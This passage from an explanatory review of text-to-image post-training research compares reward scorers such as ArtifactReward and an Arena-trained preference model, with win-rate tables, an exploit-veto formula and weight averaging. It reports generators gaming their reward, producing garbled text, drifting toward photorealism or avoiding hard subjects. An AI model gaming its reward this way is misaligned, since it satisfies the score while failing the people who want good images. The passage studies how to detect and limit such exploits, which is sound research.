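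The tuning changed only the wording of the question and used about 200 labelled images. An automatic procedure collects images that the model misjudges, has a language model criticize and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that work best. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 and tied in 2, an accuracy of 0.80. The best existing scorer, ImageReward, reached 0.68. Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so these pairs may include some of the images used for tuning. A short question can't contain the details of 200 images, which limits how much this overlap could inflate the result, but a test on new images would be more convincing.

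The tuning runs provide separate evidence. GPT-4o graded realism and aesthetics on the WISE benchmark.

| Generator and reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
| 1 billion parameters, object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| 7 billion parameters, HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
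| 7 billion parameters, object detector | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |

Tuning with HPS alone had lowered the larger generator's realism score below its original 0.547. Adding ArtifactReward raised the score above that original value. Aesthetics fell in the HPS runs, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

Human judgements would strengthen the evidence. ArtifactReward and the benchmark both use a vision-language model to judge whether a picture looks realistic, so they may share mistakes. A generator tuned on ArtifactReward could also raise its score by avoiding hands and rackets instead of learning to draw them.

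### Five million votes and a list of exploits

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* trains a much larger preference scorer, with 27 billion parameters, on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from different generators. To make the scorer less sensitive to low-level details, it varies brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% and adds slight noise to the training images. The paper doesn't test the scorer without these changes. Random noise is a weak substitute for an attack, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

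Training the scorer on more votes did help. Gemini judged the images on 1,000 prompts. With the paper's first combination of rewards, the tuned generator beat the untuned one 53.7% of the time when the scorer had learned from 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with all of them. But as the only reward, even the scorer trained on all the votes hardly improved the generator, as the table shows.

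| Reward | Win rate with the Arena scorer | Win rate with PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference scorer only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Plus a checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Plus checks for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Plus exploit detectors, as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Plus exploit detectors, as an extra reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the weights with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

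The researchers wrote the detectors after examining 205 failures of the generator in the third row. They found two recurring exploits, garbled text and a drift toward photorealism. If $z$ is an image's normalized preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit, the veto replaces $z$ with

$$\bar{z} = z - v\max(z, 0)$$

An exploiting image with $z = 1.2$ drops to 0, while one with $z = -0.4$ keeps its score. Clean images get no bonus. When the detectors instead rewarded clean images, the win rate with the Arena scorer fell by about 11 points, probably because satisfying the detectors became a goal in itself.

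The veto alone didn't raise the win rate. The difference between 64.2% and 63.5% is well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points on each figure. The veto did change which prompts failed. Without it, the generator clearly lost on 204 prompts, and with it on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging the two generators' weights gave the best result, including on 791 prompts from another source, where each generator had a win rate of 56.3% and the averaged one reached 60.1%.

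It is unclear how much the detectors contribute to that gain. Averaging halves any weight change that only one run made, so it works partly like LoRA scaling, which limits overoptimization without a detector. Averaging two checkpoints of the same run helped less, but those checkpoints probably share most of their changes. A fairer comparison would average two separate runs without detectors.

In blind votes on Arena, the untuned FLUX.2 scored 1,133, the version without detectors 1,190 and the averaged version 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, the averaged version's 69-point lead over the untuned model means winning about 60% of comparisons between them. Its 12-point lead over the version without detectors is within the margin of error, so the votes show that the whole recipe works but not that the detectors matter.

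### Whether corrections cover only known exploits

A common objection is that each correction covers only the exploits someone has already seen. This applies to the Arena detectors, since a new exploit would get its full score until someone noticed it. The early fooling-image experiments also support the objection, because repeatedly retraining a digit classifier on its own fooling images didn't stop the search from finding new ones.

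The objection applies less to ArtifactReward, whose question describes a broad class of defects. It improved realism with several rewards and on two generators of different sizes, though both were versions of Janus-Pro. Adversarial training covers every change within its radius, including ones nobody has tried, but most exploits that people notice lie outside that radius. Adv-GRPO depends least on a list, because any difference from the reference images can lower the score, but it can't correct a flaw that those images share.

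A partial list of exploits may still be useful if a few of them cause most of the damage. The audit of FLUX.2 found only two recurring ones, and when the same researchers tuned Ideogram 4, another generator, they saw no clear hacking and wrote no detectors. But blocking one exploit may lead the generator to another that was previously less rewarding. Researchers could test this by running the veto with only the garbled-text detector and checking whether the generator drifts toward photorealism, the other exploit, more often than it does without any veto.
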